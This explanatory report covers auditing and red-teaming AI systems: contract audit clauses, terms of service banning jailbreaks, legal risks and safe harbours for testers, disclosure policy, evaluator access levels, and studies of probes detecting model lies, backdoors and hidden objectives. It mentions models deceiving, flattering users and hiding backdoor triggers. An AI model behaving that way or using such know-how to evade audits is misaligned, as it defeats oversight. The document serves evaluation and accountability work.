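The sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law turn Article 25(4) into a warranty. Each party promises that it has a written agreement requiring its suppliers to provide the information, technical access and assistance it reasonably needs to comply with the Act. The clause excludes "the sharing of Intellectual Property Rights" that the supplier hasn't otherwise licensed. A developer could try to use that exclusion to withhold its test sets or its internal instructions to the model.

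The assistance under this clause goes to whichever party hired the supplier in question, so a city would know that its supplier had an agreement with the developer but wouldn't receive the information. If the supplier had only accepted the developer's standard terms, the warranty might be untrue from the start. The city could then claim for breach of contract, but its auditor would still have no access.

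*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, written by Bridge, Costales and colleagues for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, offers contract terms that favour the customer. They require the supplier to name any third-party model underneath its product and to summarise the model developer's restrictions on its use. The supplier must also summarise its contract with the developer, but only as far as that contract permits. The customer must obey every restriction disclosed before signing, even if the supplier isn't allowed to summarise the rest of the developer's contract.

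The toolkit's audit clause allows one audit a year, with more after a security incident or if a regulator requires them. The customer or its auditor can interview staff and obtain the information needed to verify compliance "with this Section 11", which covers security. The drafters' notes describe audit rights as a way to enforce "other obligations" too, but the clause doesn't cover accuracy or bias, or mention the developer. A customer that wants a bias audit would have to widen the clause.

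| Wording | What the customer gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator's position expected by the Society for Computers & Law | Whatever the developer promised the supplier | The supplier adds no promise of its own |
| Society for Computers & Law, warranty on suppliers | A promise that agreements with suppliers exist | The information goes to the party that hired the supplier |
| Bridge and colleagues, disclosure clause | The model's name and the restrictions on its use | The developer can keep its contract terms confidential |
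| Bridge and colleagues, audit clause | A yearly audit of the supplier | It covers security only |

Contracts now in use also assign the roles under the Act. *EU AI Act compliance*, an appendix to the customer contract of the software company Unless, names Unless as the "provider" of the AI system. This wording helps the customer, because the provider is the party that can demand documentation and assistance from the model's developer, but it doesn't give the customer's auditor access to the developer.

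### What vendors offer instead of an audit

Bridge and colleagues tell customers' lawyers to expect vendors to offer summary reports instead of audit rights. Vendors strongly resist on-site visits, citing competition, disruption and liability to third parties. The usual compromise is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls, mainly on security, worked over several months. Sometimes several customers share one assessment, or an independent auditor works under a non-disclosure agreement.

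These observations concern AI vendors in general, but a developer with thousands of API customers has even stronger reasons to prefer a standard report. Such a report can reassure a city that the developer controls who can read applicants' data, but it can't show whether the model refers foreign-born applicants more often. Bridge and colleagues also warn that it may not cover risks specific to AI.

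Written questionnaires are cheaper than audits, but a supplier can't verify the answers without access. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to accept audits by that customer or its chosen auditor, and to impose the same data protection duties on its subcontractors. If a supplier sends applicants' details to a developer on the city's behalf, this duty can also apply to the developer. It covers only the handling of personal data, not general testing of the model.

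A supplier or auditor with an API account can also test the developer's model directly by sending it inputs, as far as the public terms allow.

### What testing the finished system can show

An auditor doesn't need the developer's help to find out whether the tool treats people differently. The university team found the six-point gap in referral rates by testing only the finished system. If that gap exceeds the contract's limit, it can establish a breach regardless of which part of the tool caused it, because the supplier is responsible for the whole tool.

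Finding the cause is harder. With the supplier's cooperation, the team could repeat the test while changing one part at a time. It could replace the supplier's instructions with plain ones, or the developer's model with another company's. Suppose it gets these gaps in referral rates:

| | Supplier's instructions | Plain instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 6 points | 1 point |
| Another company's model | 1 point | 1 point |

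With 2,000 pairs of applications in each test, the margin of error on the difference is about three points, so the fall from six points to one is unlikely to be chance. Neither the model nor the instructions produce the large gap alone. Perhaps the instructions tell the model to look for irregular documents, and this model treats foreign birth certificates as irregular. Either company could fix the problem, and each could blame the other. If the gap had been six points in both cells of the top row and one point in both cells of the bottom row, the developer's model would have been the likely source.

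The same experiment can't show why the model behaves this way, whether the developer already knew about the fault, or whether it will return in the next version. Schnurr notes that tests of a finished system can miss security weaknesses in its components, and that a developer may know of incidents in other products that use the same model. Results can also become outdated quickly when a tool searches the web or uses a database that changes daily.

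Past decisions can also be hard to audit. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs that are under their control, but a supplier that uses an API typically can't see the developer's logs. If an applicant complains about a referral made in March, the auditor may be unable to tell which version of the model handled it, or whether one of the developer's filters altered the answer.

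The supplier can preserve much of this evidence itself. A city could require it to record the full text it sends to the model, the model's answer, the date and the model version that the API reports. The contract could also require the supplier to run the auditor's test cases with parts of the system replaced, as in the table, and to repeat the main test before adopting a new model.

That last promise depends partly on the developer. The toolkit by Bridge and colleagues lets a customer keep a model version for at least twelve months, with ninety days' notice before support ends. A supplier can safely agree to this only if the developer will keep the old version running for that long. The records would contain applicants' personal details, so the city would have to decide how long the supplier may keep them and who may read them.

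## Public terms of service and testing without permission

The public terms would seldom prevent the university team from sending its pairs of benefit applications directly to the developer's model, because the team only asks ordinary questions and counts the answers. The terms are a bigger obstacle for red-teamers, whose tests often succeed only by making the model do something the terms prohibit customers from making it do.

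### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas found the same version still in place in October. The table below uses the restrictions in the May 2025 version. OpenAI repeats them word for word in its agreement for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, so they have probably not changed.

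Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, are its contract with API customers and require them to follow its *Usage Policy*. According to ConductAtlas, the current version of that policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The wording from Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* dates from April 2025, and a 2026 summary by ConductAtlas lists the same bans on reverse engineering and competing models.

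| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans it | Bans it without prior authorisation, and names jailbreaking | Leaves it to a separate Prohibited Use Policy |
| Reverse engineering | Bans it, including attempts to copy the model through its outputs | Bans it, along with duplicating the service | Bans it |
| Extracting data | Bans it except as the service permits | Has no general ban in these two documents | Bans extracting the underlying data or the weights |
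| Building competing models | Bans using outputs for this, with narrow exceptions | Bans it without approval; also bans training an AI model on outputs without authorisation | Bans it |

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's policy forbids attempting one "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so even well-intentioned testers need permission.

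Other clauses restrict work that looks harmless. A team might train a small model on Claude's answers to detect evasive ones. This model wouldn't compete with Claude, but Anthropic's policy requires permission to train "an AI model" on outputs, whether or not the model competes. The policy's examples are scraping and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so the team could argue that Anthropic meant to restrict only copying. OpenAI expressly allows customers to train models that classify data, provided they don't distribute or sell them. A team that published its model so that others could repeat the test would lose that exception and would have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.

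Google's ban on extracting "underlying data" creates a problem for privacy researchers, because one way to test whether a model has memorised people's phone numbers is to try to make it repeat some of its training data.

Testers also need the right kind of account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individuals, prohibit extracting outputs automatically, so a researcher can't run thousands of test questions through a personal ChatGPT subscription. The API is meant for automated queries, but OpenAI forbids customers from getting around its usage limits, and Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection or get past its guardrails.

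Some software companies forbid customers to publish performance tests. Neither OpenAI's main agreement nor Anthropic's Commercial Terms contains such a clause, and both give customers ownership of the outputs. Both contracts incorporate other documents, including OpenAI's Sharing and Publication Policy and Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, which a tester should check before publishing. OpenAI's agreement bars customers from making public statements about their relationship with the company without written permission. Writing "we queried the model through its public API" probably doesn't break that rule, but it could still worry a cautious university lawyer.

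### From a refusal to a lawsuit

The mildest sanction, and usually the first a tester meets, is a request refused by the model or a filter. Anthropic states that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user has broken its policy. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Even slowing the account can spoil an experiment, because a team limited after 300 hostile prompts may get too few answers on the topics it left until last.

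Suspension requires little proof. Anthropic can suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that someone is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI can suspend a customer who violates the agreement. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, which for a red-teamer would mean stopping the test.

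One person's test can also affect colleagues. A university that holds the account is responsible for everything its students do with it. OpenAI may ask the university to suspend a student who breaks the rules, and may suspend the student itself if the university is slow to act. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a different account.

The federal agreement shows that a large customer can get better terms than a graduate student, including more protection against being cut off. Under its main text, OpenAI may suspend a federal agency only if the law requires it or to deal with a "Security Emergency", and under an addendum, disputes over other violations go through the government's procedure for contract disputes. The agency still isn't allowed to bypass safeguards, and the definition of an emergency is wide enough to include use that could make OpenAI liable.

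Besides closing a tester's account, a developer can bring a legal claim. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements require private arbitration for most disputes after an attempt to settle, but the company can still ask a court to order the tester to stop the conduct. Such an order could hurt a tester more than a claim for money.

### Contract, hacking and copyright law in the United States

To win damages for breach of contract, a developer generally has to show a loss, which is difficult if a researcher ran some jailbreaks, reported them and harmed nobody. The contract may also limit damages. Anthropic's terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits, so a researcher who spent $400 in that period would owe at most $400, as far as the law allows such a cap. The cap doesn't cover third parties' claims against Anthropic that arise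 from the researcher's use, and the researcher may have to pay those claims.

OpenAI's terms are harsher on testers. Its agreement has the same twelve-month cap but lifts it for "willful misconduct". A red-teamer breaks the rule on safeguards deliberately, so OpenAI could argue that the cap doesn't apply. The agreement also lets OpenAI claim lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer didn't exceed his authorised access by looking up a licence plate for a bribe, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a tester with a valid account who asks questions that the terms of service forbid has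 a good defence. The defence is much weaker after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A suspended tester who opens a second account takes a similar risk.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers obtained an exemption. Other researchers then petitioned for one to study bias and similar problems in generative AI, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused it on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, for example through account suspensions, and that an exemption wouldn't remove them. If so, section 1201 is probably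 a smaller obstacle for AI researchers than the terms of service. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so researchers can try again for 2027.

Some testing without permission can also be a crime. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy doesn't bind companies that sue, and it defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which might not include a test for racial bias. A developer's promise can't protect a tester from prosecution for getting an image model to produce something illegal to create, such as sexual images of children.

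Developers have rarely needed to use these laws against testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its examples of legal threats from computer security and social media research. Its main AI example is the *New York Times* copyright suit, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit, so its argument is weak evidence of how it would treat a university. But the case shows that a developer may call unwelcome testing "hacking" when it has something to lose.

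### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre and 22 co-authors published their proposal in March 2024, along with an open letter to AI companies. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users reasons when enforcing their rules, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

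"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers have lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. It describes an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted film scenes. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company banned his credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

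This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. The artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's co-authors, and Longpre and colleagues withhold most other cases to protect the people involved. They learned about researchers' fears through informal conversations, which they acknowledge left out people who had been deterred from doing such research at all. According to the paper, researchers sometimes chose milder attacks than the ones that mattered most, or shared results only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because they could download the weights and nobody could close their accounts, although they would have preferred to test systems that millions of people were using.

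The proposal asked companies for two promises, one of which was a legal safe harbour. Under it, a company would not sue or threaten researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

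The technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account, because a company that had promised not to sue could still end the project by closing the account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even when the findings were against its interests. It would run an access programme with independent review of applications, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

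In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

The most important condition for Longpre and colleagues was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher who had followed every rule could lose protection after publishing something that embarrassed the company. Under the proposal, researchers could defend their work in court by showing that they had followed the published rules.

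### Who has adopted it

OpenAI made the clearest change. Before the paper came out, it read an early draft and extended its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope unclear. For example, a journalist who tests a model for political bias may not count as academic.

That promise is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's contract. The list of forbidden acts has no exception for research, and the agreement is, by its own terms, the entire agreement between the parties. It incorporates the usage policies, the publication policy and the service-specific terms, but doesn't list a safe harbour. A court might still hold OpenAI to a public promise, especially if a researcher relied on it. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the agreement that incorporates the promise.

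In 2024, Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed their findings appropriately, according to a summary of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Cohere made no express promise not to sue testers. The other safe harbours in the summary covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account.

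Anthropic's policy of November 2026 still relies on permission in advance. It allows security research on systems that the user owns, or whose owner has agreed, and research within an authorised bug bounty. These terms help a company that wants to use Claude to find security flaws in its own website, but they do little for someone who wants to test whether Claude encourages self-harm, unless Anthropic agrees to the test. Anthropic therefore decides whether the purpose is acceptable before the work starts, and it can suspend the account later if it suspects a violation.

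The developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised some protection to outside evaluators, but a tester who relies on public terms elsewhere must still check each company's position. Protection is most common for testers who look for security holes and least certain for those who test for bias, manipulation or harmful advice.

### Bug bounties, access programmes and disclosure

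A bug bounty pays outsiders to report the kinds of flaws a company chooses. It gives testers a reason to report privately, and usually some protection if they follow the rules. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many topics. Such bounties work well when the company and the tester can both tell whether an attempt succeeded. They are less suited to testing whether a chatbot flatters its users too much, because the two sides may disagree about how much is too much.

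Researcher-access programmes give selected applicants permission and sometimes free use of the model. Applicants have more freedom to choose their research question, but the company decides who gets access. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers never received an answer, and that many believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI. Anthropic's newer verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences similarly give approved users a version with adjusted safeguards. These programmes could be useful to red-teamers in those fields, but a bias researcher would have no reason to apply.

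In ordinary computer security, coordinated disclosure means that someone who has found a flaw tells the company privately, waits while it prepares a fix, and then publishes. If the finder published immediately, criminals could use the flaw before users had any defence.

Transluce, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026 why this custom doesn't suit every flaw in an AI model. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Traditional software holes qualify, as do a few severe failures of safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first and, for publicly available systems, waits no more than 60 days before publishing.

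Transluce places most problems with a model's conduct in its second category, behavioural flaws. These include flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or harm it.

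Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with users who believe that their families are plotting against them. Publishing this finding would not help an attacker, but a worried relative could act on it the same day. The developer may have no quick fix, because the tendency comes from the model's training rather than a single bug. Waiting sixty days to publish would mostly protect the company's reputation. The gap in the benefits tool's referrals is similar, because applicants would keep facing unequal checks during the delay.

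Under its policy, Transluce may choose not to publish details that would mainly help someone build a weapon. It may also keep some of its test prompts from the developer, because a developer that had all of them could correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the wider problem. A confidentiality agreement can override the policy, but Transluce promises to follow the policy's intent where it can.

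Transluce's policy conflicts with the safe-harbour proposal on one point. Longpre and colleagues would require researchers to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If a company applied that rule to every kind of flaw, a tester who followed Transluce's policy and published a behavioural flaw without notice could lose safe-harbour protection. Companies that adopt the proposal should therefore limit the waiting period to security vulnerabilities.

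Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to offer a safe harbour, since those without one might learn of a serious flaw from the news.

### The misuser who claims to be a researcher

Developers have good reason for caution. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent can claim to be testing the model's safeguards, and their prompts may look exactly like a red-teamer's. The company can't see the person's motives, and if it waits to find out what they do with the answer, it may be too late to prevent harm.

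Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on conduct. An impostor who used the instructions, or never reported the flaw, wouldn't have met the conditions and would have no protection. This is convincing for the promise not to sue, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did, but much less so for the promise not to suspend accounts, because the company has to act while the prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling genuine researchers from impostors is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour, and that some work may need review in advance.

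Registration is the simplest form of review. A researcher tells the company beforehand who will run the test, from which account and on what subject, so that its monitoring staff know what to expect. This takes little effort, but dishonest people can also register, and a company that knows which account is being used for the test could give it unusually careful answers.

Longpre and colleagues would therefore let universities, government bodies or non-profit groups vet and approve researchers. Each organisation would get its own API keys (the codes that identify an account) and answer for any misuse. They point to a project on Meta's social media data in which the University of Michigan acted as the trusted intermediary. For AI, they suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that already shares developers' computing credits with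 researchers.

A university knows its own staff, so impostors would find it harder to deceive, and it would risk losing its access. But the developer could still choose only friendly partners, a problem acknowledged in the proposal. People without an institution would also struggle to get access, including independent artists like Southen, whose suspensions are the paper's best-documented case.

The researchers propose that companies that won't share control over access should at least offer an open appeals process. The company would publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally with an outside reviewer. Appeals make it harder for a company to remove a critic quietly, but they can't prevent the first suspension, and a doctoral student with a deadline may not be able to wait for the result.

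How much a developer should vet a tester depends on what the test would produce. A working recipe for a pathogen is dangerous in itself, so a stranger who asks for one should first need an institution's approval. If a stranger instead sends 2,000 pairs of invented benefit applications, the answers couldn't hurt anyone, and the developer has no comparable reason to ask for more than a name and an email address.

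## How much access an evaluation needs

Permission to use the API may not give testers enough access to answer their question. They can find out whether a model treats foreign-born applicants differently by submitting two thousand pairs of benefit applications, but they cannot learn from ordinary queries whether the developer ran the safety tests it describes.

### Matching the question to the access

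The table gives the least access that can reasonably answer some common questions. It draws mainly on Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues.

| Question | Access needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product treat two groups differently on average? | Public API and enough queries | Less would mean no access at all |
| Did the model fail a task because it couldn't do it, or because it held back? | Chain of thought | Both can produce the same wrong answer |
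| Could the model help a novice make a weapon if its safeguards failed? | Helpful-only model, with filters off | Refusals hide what the model can do |
| What could a hostile customer train the model to do? | Fine-tuning | Prompts alone may not bring out the ability |
| Does the model contain a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off? | Weights and training data | The tester doesn't know the trigger |
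| Did the company follow its own safety rules? | Internal test reports, decision records and staff interviews | Querying the model can't show what its maker did |

The public API gives evaluators the same product customers use, including its filters, so it suits questions about that product. An evaluator can measure how much the safeguards add by putting the same dangerous questions to the public version and a helpful-only one. If the helpful-only model answers 80 out of 100 and the public version answers two, the safeguards account for most of the questions the public version doesn't answer.

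A chain of thought is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could tell evaluators what techniques it uses to keep the chain of thought faithful. They consider it especially valuable for evaluators to fine-tune a model when customers can do so too, since an attacker could do the same.

Investigating an incident requires different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies access by the material an investigator can obtain. Its "grey-box" category covers server logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the weights. A company that deploys another developer's model typically has this material, while a regulator who arrives afterwards may have only inputs and outputs. If an agent deletes a customer's files, an investigator will probably learn more from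 those logs than from log-probabilities. An agreement should therefore list the items it grants instead of promising "grey-box access".

### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues offer such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities, like helping with cyberattacks. Each of their three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
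| Model | Black-box API; versions saved during training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of the rule that picks each token; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for each possible token); fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included topics with both harmless and dangerous uses; the document setting out intended behaviour; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the data sets; how the company selected the data and what safety precautions it took |
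| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of connections to tools and data; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent, including how it filters outside sources |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about the company's tests, including conflicting results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
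| Safety measures | List of measures; design and measured performance of filters and monitors; refusal logic | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety data sets, including hostile prompts; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Same minimum | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps, especially when the decision to release depends on the evaluation's results. They think companies could already provide AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

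The levels largely describe what companies have given evaluators, which may differ from what evaluators need. For example, AL2 requires no more disclosure about training data than AL1, because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more. Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 leaves too little time to design new tests and that AL2 gives longer, but both levels have the same minimum time. Actual tests have often been shorter. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

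The biggest omission is the number of queries. An evaluator could receive everything in AL3 and still be limited to 1,000 queries a day.

### How far readers can trust the result

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence readers can have in them. An audit at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels takes a few weeks to a few months and uses API access to several versions of the model, with chains of thought and logits. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. An audit at the second level takes months and uses grey-box access. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, so the audit can catch a company that reported only its best results.

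The third level requires white-box access over several years and should reveal most of what a company conceals, including large undisclosed training runs. The fourth is meant to work even when a company is actively trying to deceive its auditors, but Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible in January 2026. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that the first level would cost at least $300,000 to $600,000 and the second at least about $1 million. They recommend the first level for all leading developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

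### What the access, data and compute study found

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps, and whether more data or computing power can replace it. In each of three simulated audits, they trained a probe, a small neural network that takes what an auditor can see of a model and estimates the answer to the audit question. They varied the number of the model's internal layers available to the probe, the amount of data, and the size of the probe, and ran every combination 64 times.

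| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Same as for fairness | Reply text; summary of log-probabilities; internal signals at six depths |
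| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness audit, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than the level of access. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access to the model reduced it by 1 to 3. The fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has the information needed to measure it.

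Access mattered most in the audit for swapped answers. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means separating honest from dishonest answers perfectly. Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing, and using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

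These results depend on how carefully the hypothetical developer cheated. The researchers chose substitute answers that the model gave with similar confidence. When they used a cruder method, the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly every swap. A real auditor can't know in advance how careful a dishonest developer will be.

For lies, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe could see, the one nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. The next table shows the average scores of the largest probes.

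| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, first hidden layer added | 3,000 transcripts, first hidden layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, 30 times as much data more than made up for the lack of access to the hidden layer, provided the probe also had log-probabilities. On Gemma, the two performed about equally. On Llama and especially Qwen, the extra data wasn't enough. The experiment may understate the benefit of more data, because the largest samples mostly added more transcripts about the same few hundred statements.

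The probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie. They were trained on models instructed to deceive, and with the most data and full access they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous. More data made the probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse on the new kinds, perhaps because they fitted the details of the first kind too closely.

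Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, and that rules for audits should specify all three. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one form of access can replace another, and give backdoors as an example. The two positions are compatible, because Goyal and colleagues didn't test for backdoors or vary access to chains of thought, helpful-only models, fine-tuning or training data. Their fairness and swapped-answer results also come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, so they are weak evidence of exactly how much an audit of a large language model would require.

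The "exchange rate" is also hard to use in a negotiation, because to measure it for a closed model, a researcher would need the access that the developer is refusing. The developer could run the experiment itself, or let a government institute do so, and publish the result.

### When black-box tests are enough

Black-box tests work well for proving that a fault exists. If a tester gets the public product to give dangerous medical advice, the developer can't dismiss the result by pointing to its internal records, and other customers can try the same prompt. Black-box tests also work well for measuring averages over a known set of inputs, as the fairness audit showed. They expose less of the developer's technology than tests that need more access, such as log-probabilities, which researchers have used to work out parts of a model's design.

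Black-box tests are much weaker evidence that a fault doesn't exist than that one does. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access didn't. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, considers black-box tests unlikely to find even basic backdoors. It recommends combining white-box tests with checks of the training data, but warns that thorough checks of the largest models take a lot of computing power.

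A black-box test can also miss bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes signals inside a model and measures how its predictions change. The method often revealed substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test showed little. Access to the model's internals showed the researchers where to look. They then confirmed the bias by varying the inputs in a different way, so a black-box tester could have found it with a better test.

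A city should be cautious about a black-box evaluation that finds "no bias" in its benefits tool, because the testers may have varied the wrong details in the inputs.

### How many queries a rare failure takes

Even when black-box access is enough, the tester needs enough queries. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each query. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number must fall to 0.05:

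n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Failure rate | Queries needed | Time at 1,000 a day | Time at 50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days | 6 days |

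A developer that sets the rate limit and the length of the test determines which failures the evaluator is likely to find. An evaluator limited to 1,000 queries a day for one week can send 7,000 queries, which gives only an even chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 queries.

If none of the 7,000 queries fails, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300. A product that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail on more than 400 of them.

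Measuring a failure rate takes far more queries than finding one failure. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a fifth of its true value, an evaluator needs to see about 96 failures, which takes about 960,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a day, the test would take more than two and a half years.

The formula assumes that the queries are independent and resemble the use the evaluator cares about. Sending one question 30,000 times reveals little about how the model answers other questions. Red-teamers can find rare failures faster by choosing prompts that are likely to cause them, but their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary customers will encounter those failures.

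Log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries an evaluation needs. If the failure is choosing answer B in a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can read the probability of B directly, even if it is only 1 in 10,000. If the model is writing an essay, thousands of different texts might count as failures, so the evaluator still has to collect samples.

No realistic quota helps a tester find a well-hidden backdoor. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. A tester making 1,000 random guesses a day would need about 1.7 million years for a 95% chance of finding it.

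### Faults that spoil API tests, and terms that prevent them

A large quota is of little use if the model changes during the test. Brundage and colleagues list problems that evaluators face, including unannounced changes, low rate limits, and software errors that appear only after hours of testing. They rely partly on their own experience and don't say how often each problem occurs. Several of them work for organisations that test models, so they know the problems firsthand but also have an interest in better access.

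The contract terms in the table are one way to deal with these problems.

| Fault | Effect on the test | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model during the test | The results mix two models | **Fixed version:** the developer keeps the same weights, system prompt and filters until the test ends |
| A busy service switches to a weaker model, or to a quantized one, which uses less precise numbers to save computing power | The test may miss abilities or failures of the full model | **No substitution:** the API returns an error instead, and every answer identifies the version that produced it |
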